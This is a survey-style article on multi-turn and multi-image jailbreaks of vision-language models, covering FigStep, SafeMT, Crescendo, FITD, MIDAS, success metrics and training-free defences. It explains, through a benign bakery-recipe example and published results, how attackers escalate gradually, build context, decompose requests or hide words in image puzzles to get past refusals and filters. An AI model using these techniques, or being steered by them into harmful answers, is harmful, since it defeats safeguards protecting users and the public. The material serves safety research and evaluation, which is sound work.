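# Multi-turn jailbreaks of multimodal language models and training-free defences against them

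## Background: models that read images, jailbreaks and how success is counted

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text as input. The most common kind, the vision-language model, answers in text. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for instructions for committing a crime. A jailbreak is input designed to make the model answer such a request anyway.

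A jailbreak can use one message or several. A turn is one user message and the model's reply. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker works towards the aim over two or more turns, with later requests building on earlier ones. If the model reads images, the attacker can also divide the request between several pictures, or between pictures and text. An attack fragment is the part of the attack carried by a single turn, image or piece of text, and it may look harmless by itself. Some defences against these attacks retrain the model, while others work at inference time, when the model is in use.

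### Image encoder, connector and language model

A vision-language model typically has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its content. A connector, which can be as simple as one linear layer, converts these embeddings into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted embeddings and the user's text as input and generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

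Builders of a multimodal system usually start with a language model that has already had safety training on text. They then attach an encoder and train the combination on pictures paired with text. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) note in *FigStep* that the builders of MiniGPT-4, an early open model, trained only the connector, while those of LLaVA-1.5 trained the connector and the language model but not the encoder. This training may never include a harmful request in the form of a picture. Gong and colleagues describe the resulting image embeddings as "only semantically but not safely aligned" with the text, meaning that the model can read the picture but was not trained to refuse harmful requests presented that way.

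They tested this by giving three models the same harmful instructions in two forms, entirely as typed text and with the instruction drawn into an image. On 50 questions, using the image raised the share of harmful answers from 60% to 92% for LLaVA-1.5, from 30% to 90% for MiniGPT-4 and from 0% to 82% for CogVLM. CogVLM often failed to interpret questions that came without an image, so its 0% is not evidence of safety.

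Those models are old, and the gap has since changed. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models, four of them released as multimodal from the start. The models refused 79% to 100% of harmful requests typed without an image. When a computer-generated picture carried the harm and the text asked neutrally about the activity shown, they refused 10% to 93%. They refused 62% to 100% of requests when the harmful text was drawn into the image, so models now refuse this 2023 trick more often than a picture that shows the harm without words. Li and colleagues trace this to the language model itself, where refusal depends largely on a small set of neurons that respond to text, 88 per model on average. Silencing these neurons lowered refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points on requests like those used to find them. They found no comparably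 compact set for images. Models probably refuse drawn text more often because they decode it into words, which activate the text neurons.

Li and colleagues also concluded that refusal depends mainly on the text of the request rather than the image. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*. They attached an empty white picture to requests that never mentioned an image, and refusal shifted clearly in 17 of 22 model settings, with 10 becoming stricter and 7 looser. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of requests. Most of Li and colleagues' models refused over 90% of the plainly harmful requests without any picture, so adding one could not increase refusals much. Even so, the blank-image result is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the text matters.

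Written safety instructions do not close the gap between text and image requests either. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) added such instructions to three reasoning models and gave them 100 FigStep requests as text and as images. Harmful answers rose from 0.0% with text to 51.5% with images in one model, from 2.0% to 21.0% in another and from 25.3% to 39.2% in the third.

It is less certain why the two kinds of input stay apart. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) found that a larger distance between a model's image and text embeddings correlated with a greater likelihood of answering harmful requests. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) presents evidence that no linear mapping can fully align existing vision and language representations, and hypothesises that this explains many failures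 of such models. Attacks do not always work better as images than as text. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) built attacks in matching visual and textual versions. Against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, one attack succeeded on 40.9% of requests as images and 10.7% as text, but another succeeded on 13.8% as images and 39.6% as text. Models misunderstood the second attack more often in its visual version, which left them less able to supply what the attacker wanted.

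### The conversation history and the black-box attacker

Das, Jawad and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, write the model's answer as a conditional probability. Let $Q_i$ be the user's text at turn $i$, $V$ the image, and $H_i$ the history, which holds the messages, images and answers of all earlier turns. The probability of an answer $R$ with tokens $r_1, \dots, r_T$ is then

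$$P(R \mid Q_i, V, H_i) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(r_t \mid Q_i, V, H_i, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}).$$

Each token depends on the current message $Q_i$, the picture, the earlier conversation and the part of the answer already written. The same message can therefore lead to quite different answers. For example, "How long does the second step take?" is an innocent question after a bread recipe but a request for a dangerous detail after a description of a dangerous process. A filter that receives only $Q_i$ cannot distinguish the two cases.

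The conversation history also contains the model's own answers, so an attacker can get the model to write some of the context that a later request relies on. In *SafeMT*, a set of test conversations with images, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025) observed that models gave harmful answers more readily after describing a sensitive picture themselves.

Most of this work assumes a black-box attacker, who can send text and images and read the replies but, like an ordinary customer of a commercial service, has no access to the model's weights or internal activity. This assumption rules out attacks that use the weights to calculate small changes to an image's pixels. Gong and colleagues limit the attacker to one turn with no earlier conversation and allow at most changes to settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Das and colleagues allow a sequence of turns. The attacker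 reads every reply and so learns from refusals too. An adaptive attack changes in response to the model's answers, or to a defence the attacker knows about.

### From single images to conversations

In November 2023 two groups published attacks that put a request into a picture. FigStep draws the harmful instruction as text in an image and keeps the accompanying message neutral. On 500 questions and six open models, its average success rate was 82.50%, compared with 44.80% for typed questions, counting a question as a success if any of five attempts worked. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios. Each question has three images (a generated picture, the key phrase drawn as text, and both together), which gives 5,040 pairs of question and image. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the average success rate was 41.01% for text alone, 45.37%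 with the generated picture and 72.14% with the picture and drawn phrase together, so most of the increase came from adding the drawn phrase. Results varied widely by scenario. For illegal activity the rate rose from 5.25% to 77.32%, while for financial advice it was already 92.16% with text alone, partly because the benchmark requires a disclaimer and a risk warning there. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026) still used the same 1,680 questions to test its attacks.

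Multi-turn attacks developed separately, on models that read only text. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such attacks, cites examples from 2024 onwards, and one of the best known, Crescendo, dates from that year. Researchers combined multi-turn attacks with images in 2025. Zhu and colleagues built 8,000 conversations with images, each two to eight turns long, and found that the rate of harmful answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 15.4% for a single message to 50.8% at eight turns. In January 2026, Das and colleagues presented a three-turn attack and a defence, FragGuard, which scores the model's answer in pieces. *Multi-Turn Adaptive Prompting Attack on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) followed a month later. In April, *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (2026) still described multi-turn attacks on vision-language models as underexplored, and noted that most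 defences focused on single-turn text.

### Counting success

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that produce an answer a judge counts as harmful. The judge is usually another language model, used only to measure the result. Das and colleagues have two judge models score each answer for toxicity from 1 to 5 (most harmful) and keep the higher score. They count a score of 4 or more as a successful attack. The mean toxicity score is the average of these scores over all answers. Refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model explicitly declines, and over-refusal means declining harmless ones.

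If a model receives ten harmful requests and its answers score 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, three answers score at least 4, so the ASR is 30%. The mean toxicity score is 24/10 = 2.4. If four of the five answers that scored 1 are refusals and the other is off topic, the refusal rate is 40%. The ASR and the refusal rate do not add up to 100% because weak and irrelevant answers count towards neither. Liu and colleagues introduced the refusal rate for this reason, after finding models that looked safe only because they had misread the picture. If the model also refuses two of ten harmless requests, its over-refusal rate is 20%. A defence that refuses every request would have an ASR of 0% and a mean score of 1.0, but an over-refusal rate of 100%.

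*Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (2026) reports results close to that last case. It paired the unsafe items of MM-SafetyBench with safe counterparts and found that two ways of fine-tuning for safety raised refusals to nearly 100% but reduced the share of safe requests answered to almost zero.

Zhang and colleagues offer a way to read the two kinds of refusal together, using signal detection theory. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests refused, $F$ the share of harmless requests refused, and $z$ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Then

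$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(z(H) + z(F)).$$

The quantity $d'$ measures how well a model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, and $c$ is the refusal threshold. A lower $c$ means the model refuses more of both. Adding a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate from 90.1% to 96.8% on harmful requests, but also from 40.0% to 74.1% on harmless ones, so the model had mostly become stricter about all requests.

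Success rates from different papers are seldom comparable, in large part because the papers use different judges. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight text attacks on three models and scored them in several ways. An attack that translates requests into less common languages succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but in 2.7% when a judge model rated the content. In many of the supposed successes, the model had only translated the request back into English.

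The number of attempts matters too. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^K,$$

which for $p = 0.01$ rises from 1% for one attempt to about 60% for 90. Some papers divide successes by all attempts, as the survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) does in its definition. Others, like Gong and colleagues, count a question as lost if any attempt works. Real requests do not follow the formula closely, because some are much easier to get answered than others. When Azulay and colleagues re-ran FigStep on Claude Haiku 4.5, it succeeded on 33.0% of requests with one attempt and 45.9% with five. Had every request carried the same 33% chance, five independent attempts would have given about 86%.

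Differences in model version and question set also make success rates hard to compare. The same re-run measured a 3.0% success rate for FigStep on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with a single attempt, whereas *StructBreak* (2026) reports 38% for FigStep on GPT-5. The model version, judge and requests all differ, so the two figures do not show how much safer the later model is. In *MME-Safety*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) object to relying on one-dimensional metrics, and grade requests by severity and by how well each modality hides the harm.

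### Three meanings of "training-free"

Papers use "training-free" and "plug-and-play" for defences with quite different installation requirements. In the narrowest use, the defence consists only of instructions and existing models. For example, FragGuard passes the answer to three off-the-shelf language models, and Das and colleagues describe it as needing no training or fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues place a short safety prompt before the user's question and also call this defence "training-free". On a 168-question version of MM-SafetyBench, the prompt cut the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5-7B from 77.33% to 15.68%, though it was less effective for models that were worse at following instructions.

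Other defences leave the protected model unchanged but train a guard model, a separate model that judges whether a request, an answer or a conversation is harmful. Zhu and colleagues describe their dialogue moderator as "plug-and-play". They fine-tuned Google's small Gemma-3-4B on 7,000 examples from their own benchmark to infer the user's intent and supply a matching safety rule. Developers can attach the moderator to many models without retraining them, but it is not training-free in the strict sense, which excludes training a guard as well as training the protected model. Its performance may also depend on how closely new attacks resemble its training examples.

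Training-free defences also include methods that change the model's internal state while it computes an answer. These methods leave the weights unchanged but require access to the internal state, which customers of closed commercial services do not have. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the principle in one open model, although they meant their experiment as an explanation, not a defence. They recorded how a blank image changed the internal state, then applied the same change when the model processed requests without an image. This raised refusals by 21 percentage points. Removing the change from requests with an image lowered refusals by 17 points. A random change of the same size had neither effect.

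## Spreading harmful intent over several turns

The survey *SoK* describes three ways to spread a harmful request over a conversation. The attacker can escalate gradually, build a context that makes a later request look legitimate, or split the request into questions that look harmless. All three rely on the conversation history, so they can also work on models that read images.

### Three ways to divide a request

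Suppose a bakery runs a chatbot that may answer customers' questions but must not reveal the recipe for its ginger biscuits.

In gradual escalation, the attacker starts with a safe topic and moves towards the target in small steps. A customer might ask about the history of ginger biscuits, then what makes them crisp, then how this bakery gets them so crisp, and finally what quantities it uses. Crescendo works this way, and its messages refer to the model's earlier answers. Foot-in-the-Door (FITD), another well-known attack, is named after the persuasion technique of getting someone to agree to a small request before making a larger one.

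An attacker who builds a context uses earlier turns to change how the model interprets a later request. The customer might spend several messages discussing how to train new bakers, so that asking for the quantities looks like part of the training. Other attacks of this kind use analogy. The model answers a harmless question, and the attacker then asks for harmful content with the same structure.

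In decomposition, the attacker splits the request for the recipe into questions that seem harmless. A question about allergens reveals that the biscuits contain wheat, butter and egg, and one about their citrus taste reveals the orange peel. The attacker can also ask how much sugar is in each biscuit, as a customer with diabetes might, and what oven temperature the bakery recommends for a stale packet. These are ordinary customer questions, so a filter that checks each message for a request for the recipe would let them all through. Together, the answers reveal much of the recipe, and the attacker can combine them by hand or have the model do it.

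### Four categories and their observation scopes

*SoK* sorts 45 multi-turn attack methods by what the attacker organises. All three techniques above fall under dialogue escalation, where the attacker arranges the messages and the context they create. In strategy refinement, the attacker plans a route to the target and often revises it after seeing the model's answers. In trajectory branching, the attacker explores several related conversations and uses the results of one to steer the others. In session splitting, the attacker puts parts of the request into separate conversations and combines the answers elsewhere, as if four customers each asked the bakery's chatbot one question.

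A method can belong to several categories. Crescendo, for example, counts as both dialogue escalation and strategy refinement. Two reviewers labelled the 45 methods independently, agreed on 40, and settled the other five by discussion. The counts below come from the survey's full list and add up to more than 45 because of the overlap.

| Category | What the attacker organises | Methods | What a defender usually has to see |
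|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | Messages and the context they build | 40 | The whole conversation |
| Strategy refinement | The plan for reaching the target | 32 | The whole conversation |
| Trajectory branching | Several related attempts | 8 | Linked conversations or branches |
| Session splitting | Parts of the request in separate conversations | 3 | Linked conversations |

The last column gives the observation scope, which is how much a defence can observe: a single turn, one whole conversation, or several linked conversations. By the survey's assessment, a defender could recognise six of the 45 methods from a single turn, while 28 require the whole conversation and 11 require linked conversations. A defence with too narrow a scope can therefore miss an attack even if it correctly classifies everything within that scope. A monitor with a wider scope can update its assessment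 after every turn, so it does not have to wait until the conversation ends.

The reviewers judged these scopes by reading the methods, not by measuring working monitors. The survey also includes no experiments on trajectory branching or session splitting, because the reviewers found no implementations suited to controlled tests.

An experiment on strategy refinement compared three versions of one attack, each limited to seven turns. Against GPT-4o, a fixed plan succeeded on 54% of requests. Automatically choosing between several plans based on scores raised this to 64%, and using a language model to revise the plan from the full history raised it to 82%. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash, the rates were 27%, 34% and 47%. The attacker gained both more plans and a better way to choose between them, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

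The survey treats images as a channel that can carry any of the four kinds of attack, rather than as a separate category. Only three of the 45 methods are multimodal. One is the attack by Das and colleagues, another targets image generators, and the third, *Multi-Turn Adaptive Prompting Attack on Large Vision-Language Models*, chooses between text and images at each turn.

### Accumulated context or organised intent?

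Attacks that organise their messages carefully also tend to produce long conversations, so their success has two possible explanations. Safety behaviour might weaken as context accumulates, whatever that context contains, or the arrangement of the messages might matter more than their number.

*SoK* tested this with 100 harmful requests and three strategies. The direct strategy made the request once. The persistent strategy repeated a refused request up to ten times with small changes in wording. The escalation strategy used FITD, which began with safe, related topics and also had a limit of ten turns. GPT-4o scored the answers, and a request counted as a success if any answer received at least 4 out of 5.

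| Model | Direct request | Persistence | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Persistence added only two to six percentage points, while escalation added at least 39, so repeated asking alone does not explain escalation's success. But persistence also fills the conversation history with refusals, whereas escalation fills it with helpful answers. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this difference from the effect of gradual steps.

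A second experiment in the survey came closer to isolating the effect of order. It placed questions with labelled levels of malice before 50 harmful requests, keeping the number of turns the same across three arrangements: rising steadily in malice, repeating the low-malice questions, or mixing the levels in random order.

| Model | Rising | Low-level repetition | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
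| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

The Llama-3 results support organised intent most clearly, since the rising order succeeded far more often than either alternative. On Mistral and Qwen2, random order did as well or nearly as well. On both Vicuna models, repeating mild questions worked exactly as well as escalating, so a history of mild questions was enough. Random order failed on Vicuna, perhaps because an early blunt question produced a refusal that remained in the history. With 50 requests, the six-percentage-point gap between rising and random order on Gemma-2-9B amounts to three requests.

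The best pace of escalation also varied by model. Escalating in even steps had the highest average success rate across the seven models, at 90%. Escalating slowly at first and sharply at the end did better on Llama-3 (96% against 68%) but much worse on Qwen2 (28% against 100%).

Extra attempts and lenient judges can make an attack seem better designed than it is. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five multi-turn text attacks on 159 harmful requests under common conditions. When they limited every attack to ten exchanges with no restarts, ActorBreaker's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 64.8% to 30.8%, while Crescendo's did not fall. The choice of judge mattered even more for FITD, whose success rate on GPT-4o, with the larger budget, was 86.8% according to its own judge but 17.6% when three judges had to agree. Crescendo's rate fell only from 74.2% to 64.8%. The survey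 used a different judge from these three, so its 71% for FITD would not necessarily shrink as much, but the size of escalation's advantage is uncertain.

Crescendo still succeeded on 67.3% of requests to GPT-4o when both the budget and the judges were controlled. Zhang and colleagues then replaced its parts with those of other attacks and found that how the messages were written mattered most. The two strongest attacks under these conditions, Crescendo and X-Teaming, write each message in response to the conversation so far. This supports the idea that organisation matters and suggests that adapting to the model's answers is an important part of it.

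Some evidence also suggests that the conversation history changes how a model internally represents a harmful answer. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish harmful from harmless single-turn answers using a model's internal activity. They then took five successful Crescendo conversations with Llama-3-8B, kept the final harmful answer fixed and varied how many earlier turns came before it. As they included more turns, the classifier labelled fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. In four of the five conversations, most of the drop came from adding just one earlier turn.

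Putting the whole history into a single user message gave almost the same result, so the content of the history mattered much more than its division into turns. Hiding the model's earlier answers made the final answer look more harmful in some conversations but had little effect in others, where most of the history's effect probably came from the user's messages. Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that the classifiers may have picked up something other than harmfulness.

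The same study shows that defences against single-turn attacks can fail against multi-turn ones. In earlier work, circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content, had reduced the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54.2% of the time against the model with circuit breakers, compared with 64.2% against the original.

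### Effective horizons

An attack may take five turns without needing all five. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, a study from October, removed the earliest messages from an attack and sent the remaining ones, unchanged, in a new conversation. The target model wrote new answers to them. Let $v_j$ be the attack's score at turn $j$, $\tilde v_{j,k}$ the score after replaying only the last $k$ messages, and $\epsilon$ a small permitted loss. The effective horizon is

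$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min\{k : \tilde v_{j,k} \ge v_j - \epsilon\}.$$

For example, suppose a five-turn attack ends with a score of 5 and no loss is permitted. If replaying only the last message scores 2, replaying the last two scores 3, and replaying the last three scores 5, the effective horizon is three turns, or 60% of the attack.

Wei and colleagues measured the effective horizon of successful attacks by X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan and revise the attack, and TROJail, which trains a model to write the messages. For attacks of three or more turns, it averaged roughly 50% to 60% of the original length. In a larger test of 111 successful five-turn X-Teaming attacks, it averaged 51%, or about two and a half messages. For two-turn attacks, the average was 73% with X-Teaming and 68% with TROJail, so more than half of them needed only the final message.

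The removed turns may still have been necessary for finding the attack. An attacker who learns from the model's first answers can write a better third message, which may work without the earlier turns. The measure also depends on the judge and on chance. It takes the shortest replay that succeeds, so one lucky answer can shorten the horizon. Wei and colleagues note that repeated replays would give more reliable estimates. The result also may not apply to decomposition, where each answer supplies a different part of the whole.

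Long histories can hinder the attacker. Wei and colleagues took X-Teaming attacks that had failed after five turns, returned to the point with the highest score and allowed five more turns. Keeping the full history up to that point raised the overall success rate by an average of 10.5 percentage points across six models, while keeping only the effective horizon raised it by 17.4 points. The two methods did not use equal numbers of queries, because finding the shorter history takes extra replays, but the result suggests that more context does not always weaken a model's safety.

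Resistance varied widely among the models tested, which included recent ones. X-Teaming succeeded within the first five turns on 13.8% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 46.5% to Gemini 3.8 Flash and 80.5% to the older Llama-3.3-70B. After the additional turns with shortened histories, the total success rates rose to 33.9%, 63.5% and 95.6%.

### SafeMT: conversations with an image

The evidence so far comes from text, but every conversation in SafeMT, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, includes an image. The benchmark pairs each of 2,000 harmful requests with an image. The requests cover 17 areas, such as fraud, malware and financial advice. For each request, the benchmark also includes conversations of two, four, six and eight turns about the same image.

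Three commercial models wrote SafeMT's conversations using four techniques. They put the request into a role-play, inserted examples of harmful questions and answers, replaced a sensitive word with a reference to the image, or moved from a harmless subject to the harmful one. Zhu and colleagues edited out refusals. When they checked 200 conversations of each length, they found 84.6% reasonable and still potentially harmful. Because the conversations are scripted, SafeMT does not measure what an attacker could achieve by adapting to each model's replies.

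All 17 models gave harmful answers more often at eight turns than to a single prompt. The rates ranged from 10.7% to 41.4% for single prompts and from 42.2% to 57.1% at eight turns. The table shows six of the models and their Safety Index, the benchmark's combined score (higher is safer).

| Model | Single prompt | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 turns | 8 turns | Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
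| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 35.8% | 46.8% | 49.3% | 50.8% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5% | 32.2% | 33.9% | 36.0% | 42.8% | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 10.7% | 19.1% | 30.2% | 35.3% | 42.2% | 0.71 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20.5% | 47.2% | 50.6% | 50.9% | 54.8% | 0.56 |
| InternVL3-78B | 12.7% | 22.1% | 39.5% | 38.2% | 43.4% | 0.67 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 41.4% | 42.4% | 54.1% | 51.5% | 54.2% | 0.45 |

The rate did not rise steadily in every model. In five, it fell by 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points between four and six turns. Some requests succeeded at two and eight turns but failed at four and six. For GPT-4o, more than half of the total increase had occurred by two turns.

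GPT-4o-mini judged whether answers were safe. In a check of 150 answers from each model, it agreed with human labels 89% of the time. That error rate makes the small declines hard to interpret, but it is unlikely to explain GPT-4o's rise of 35 points. Financial advice without a disclaimer counted as unsafe, as in MM-SafetyBench, and so did medical and legal answers without one. Every model had a rate above 65% for financial advice.

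SafeMT does not show whether length or organisation causes the increase, because the longer conversations also contain different text. In another test, Zhu and colleagues varied where the malicious request appeared and found that most models were more likely to comply when it came near the end. They suggest that safety rules have less influence on a model's replies as a conversation continues. A late request also follows more preparatory turns, which would produce the same pattern.

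The image accounts for only part of the effect. Zhu and colleagues also ran four-turn conversations with images of random noise, and 11 of 14 models still gave harmful answers more often than they did to single prompts with ordinary images. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the rate was 17.6% for single prompts, 24.9% for conversations with noise and 39.7% for conversations that referred to a relevant image. Each SafeMT conversation contains only one image, so the benchmark does not test attacks that divide a request between several images.

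*MultiBreak* (2026), a text-only benchmark, found a similar pattern. Messages that looked benign alone became effective attacks in conversation, and the gap between single-turn and multi-turn attack success grew with the number of turns.

### The Safety Index

Zhu and colleagues designed the Safety Index to penalise models that fail early in a conversation or behave inconsistently. It multiplies two factors:

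$$SI = \Bigl(1 - \sum_k w_k\,ASR_k\Bigr)\bigl(1 - \operatorname{mean}(\sigma[I_j, \dots, I_n])\bigr), \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{-k}}{\sum_m e^{-m}}.$$

Here $k$ and $m$ run over the conversation lengths 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and $ASR_k$ is the attack success rate at length $k$. For each request, $I_k$ is 1 if the answer at length $k$ is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and $j$ is the shortest length at which the attack succeeds. The standard deviation $\sigma$ of the $I_k$ values from length $j$ onward measures how much the model's behaviour varies, and the formula averages it over the requests.

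The weights fall very quickly. A single prompt receives about 70.2% of the weight, two turns 25.8%, four turns 3.5%, six turns 0.5% and eight turns 0.06%. For GPT-4o, the weighted success rate is

$$0.702 \times 0.154 + 0.258 \times 0.358 + 0.035 \times 0.468 + 0.005 \times 0.493 + 0.0006 \times 0.508 \approx 0.22.$$

The first factor is therefore about 0.78. Since the published index is 0.62, the second factor must be about 0.80, which corresponds to an average standard deviation of 0.20. GPT-4o's success rate of 50.8% at eight turns has almost no effect on the first factor.

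The penalty for inconsistency can also give a less safe model a higher score. Suppose one model answers every request safely as a single prompt and unsafely at two, four, six and eight turns. Its first factor is 0.70 and its standard deviation is zero, so its index is 0.70. A second model fails only at two turns. Its first factor is slightly better, at 0.74, but the list (1, 0, 0, 0) has a standard deviation of 0.43, so its index is only 0.42, even though it is safer than the first model at three of the five lengths and no worse at the others.

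The success rates for each length are therefore more informative than the index alone. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a training method for multi-turn safety, raised the index of a 3-billion-parameter model from 0.4956 to 0.8122 and lowered the attack success rate at every length tested.

Like the attack success rate, the index does not penalise over-refusal, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect 1. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) addresses this with pairs of safe and unsafe conversations about the same scenes, in which only the user's intent differs. It measures how helpful a model is in both, and includes text-only counterparts for comparing conversations with and without images.

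## Spreading harmful intent over several images

An attacker can split a request across several images and send them all in one message, without needing a conversation. Suppose a customer asks the bakery's chatbot to write out "the item in the first picture for the product in the second". The first picture shows a recipe card and the second a ginger biscuit. Neither picture looks suspicious, and the text does not mention a recipe. The request for the biscuit recipe appears only once the model recognises both pictures and fits them into the sentence.

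### Early checks and late combination

Many filters check each input separately before the model starts its answer. Let $s(x)$ be the harm score a filter gives to an input $x$, and let $\tau$ be the score at which it blocks. For a text $t$ and images $I_1, \dots, I_n$, such a filter blocks the message if

$$\max\bigl(s(t), s(I_1), \dots, s(I_n)\bigr) \ge \tau.$$

Splitting a harmful request across several images keeps all of these scores low, even if the joint score $s(t, I_1, \dots, I_n)$ would be well above $\tau$. Lowering $\tau$ does not solve the problem, since a picture of a biscuit gets the same score whether or not it belongs to an attack.

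The model's own safety training can fail for a similar reason. The model may piece together the request only partway through its reasoning, after it has started to help. In *MIDAS*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) attribute their attack's success to this "mismatch between surface-level screening and reasoning-driven reconstruction". Observing more turns would not help a defence against such a request, because a single turn already contains every part of it and the defence has to interpret those parts together.

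Commercial image filters are poor at detecting harmful intent spread over several images. For *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) collected sets of images that look harmless one by one but imply something harmful together. One set shows coloured tablets, a plastic bag, a digital scale and a larger quantity of tablets, which together suggest someone packing drugs for sale. Filters from OpenAI, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent flagged only 10% to 30% of 287 harmful sets. The researchers merged each set into a single picture because these filters accept one image at a time. The sets contain no text or request to a model, so the test measures image moderation rather than resistance to jailbreaks.

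### One image compared with several

In *The Side Effects of Being Smart*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested models on MIR-SafetyBench, a benchmark of 2,676 requests. Each request is a single message with two to four images, and its harmful meaning depends on how the images relate. For example, two pictures might show the beginning and end of an event, while the text asks what happened in between. The researchers also presented each of 546 harmful questions both with a single image and with several.

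| Model | One image | Several images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.4% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.6% | 59.9% |
| Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 26.7% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 36.6% | 81.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 60.3% | 85.5% |

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between multi-image and single-image requests. An automatic process rewrote each multi-image request for up to five rounds, stopping once the request drew a harmful answer from a test model. Chen, Lu and colleagues describe no such selection for the single-image versions.

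Across the whole benchmark, the attack success rate was 87.6% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, 46.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B (an older model built for single images) and 15.3% for GPT-5.1. Nearly half of LLaVA's safe answers came from misunderstanding the request, whereas 87% of GPT-5.1's were refusals that correctly identified the harm. A model can therefore answer safely because it fails to combine the images, or because it combines them and recognises the harm. The most vulnerable models combine the images well but are bad at recognising the harm.

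In four open models, Chen, Lu and colleagues also found that attention was more concentrated during harmful answers than during safe ones, but only when the request had several images. They suggest that solving the puzzle draws the models' attention away from safety. This finding is a correlation and does not show that concentrated attention causes the harmful answers.

### MIDAS

MIDAS removes the most sensitive words from a request and hides fragments of them in several images that look like small puzzles. The accompanying text has neutral placeholders in place of the words, gives the model a role to play, and asks it to solve the puzzles and act on the result. The attack uses a single message and does not adapt to the model's replies.

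Liu, Jia and colleagues tested seven models on the small version of MM-SafetyBench, 249 requests from HADES and 50 from AdvBench. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 3 counted as a success.

| Model | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 93.3% | 99.2% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.6% | 92.2% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 61.1% | 80.0% |
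| GPT-5-Chat | 72.2% | 81.5% | 64.0% |
| QVQ-Max | 94.2% | 98.7% | 95.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 97.4% | not tested | not tested |
| InternVL2.5 | 59.4% | not tested | not tested |

MIDAS's success rate averaged 81.5% across the four commercial models. FigStep, a single-image attack, succeeded on 2.8% of the HADES requests to GPT-4o and none of those to GPT-5-Chat. The choice of judge made little difference. With three other judge models, MIDAS's success rate on MM-SafetyBench was 61.9% for GPT-4o and 78.0% to 82.1% for GPT-5-Chat. But all seven target models date from 2024 or 2025, and GPT-5.1's results on MIR-SafetyBench suggest that some later models resist multi-image requests much better.

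Spreading the request over several images explains only part of MIDAS's success. On the AdvBench requests to GPT-4o, the full attack succeeded 80% of the time. The rate fell to 70% when the sensitive words stayed whole, 59% without the assigned role, 50% when everything was in one image and 22% without the puzzles. The attack also succeeded less often on Gemini 2.5 Pro when the puzzles were too easy, because the model refused more often, or too hard, because it made more mistakes.

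This pattern fits the idea that the attack works by delaying when the model recovers the request. In answers to MIDAS, the sensitive words appeared on average 65% of the way through, compared with 48% for VisCRA, an attack that hides parts of a single image. The delay is partly due to the design, since MIDAS has the model solve the puzzles first.

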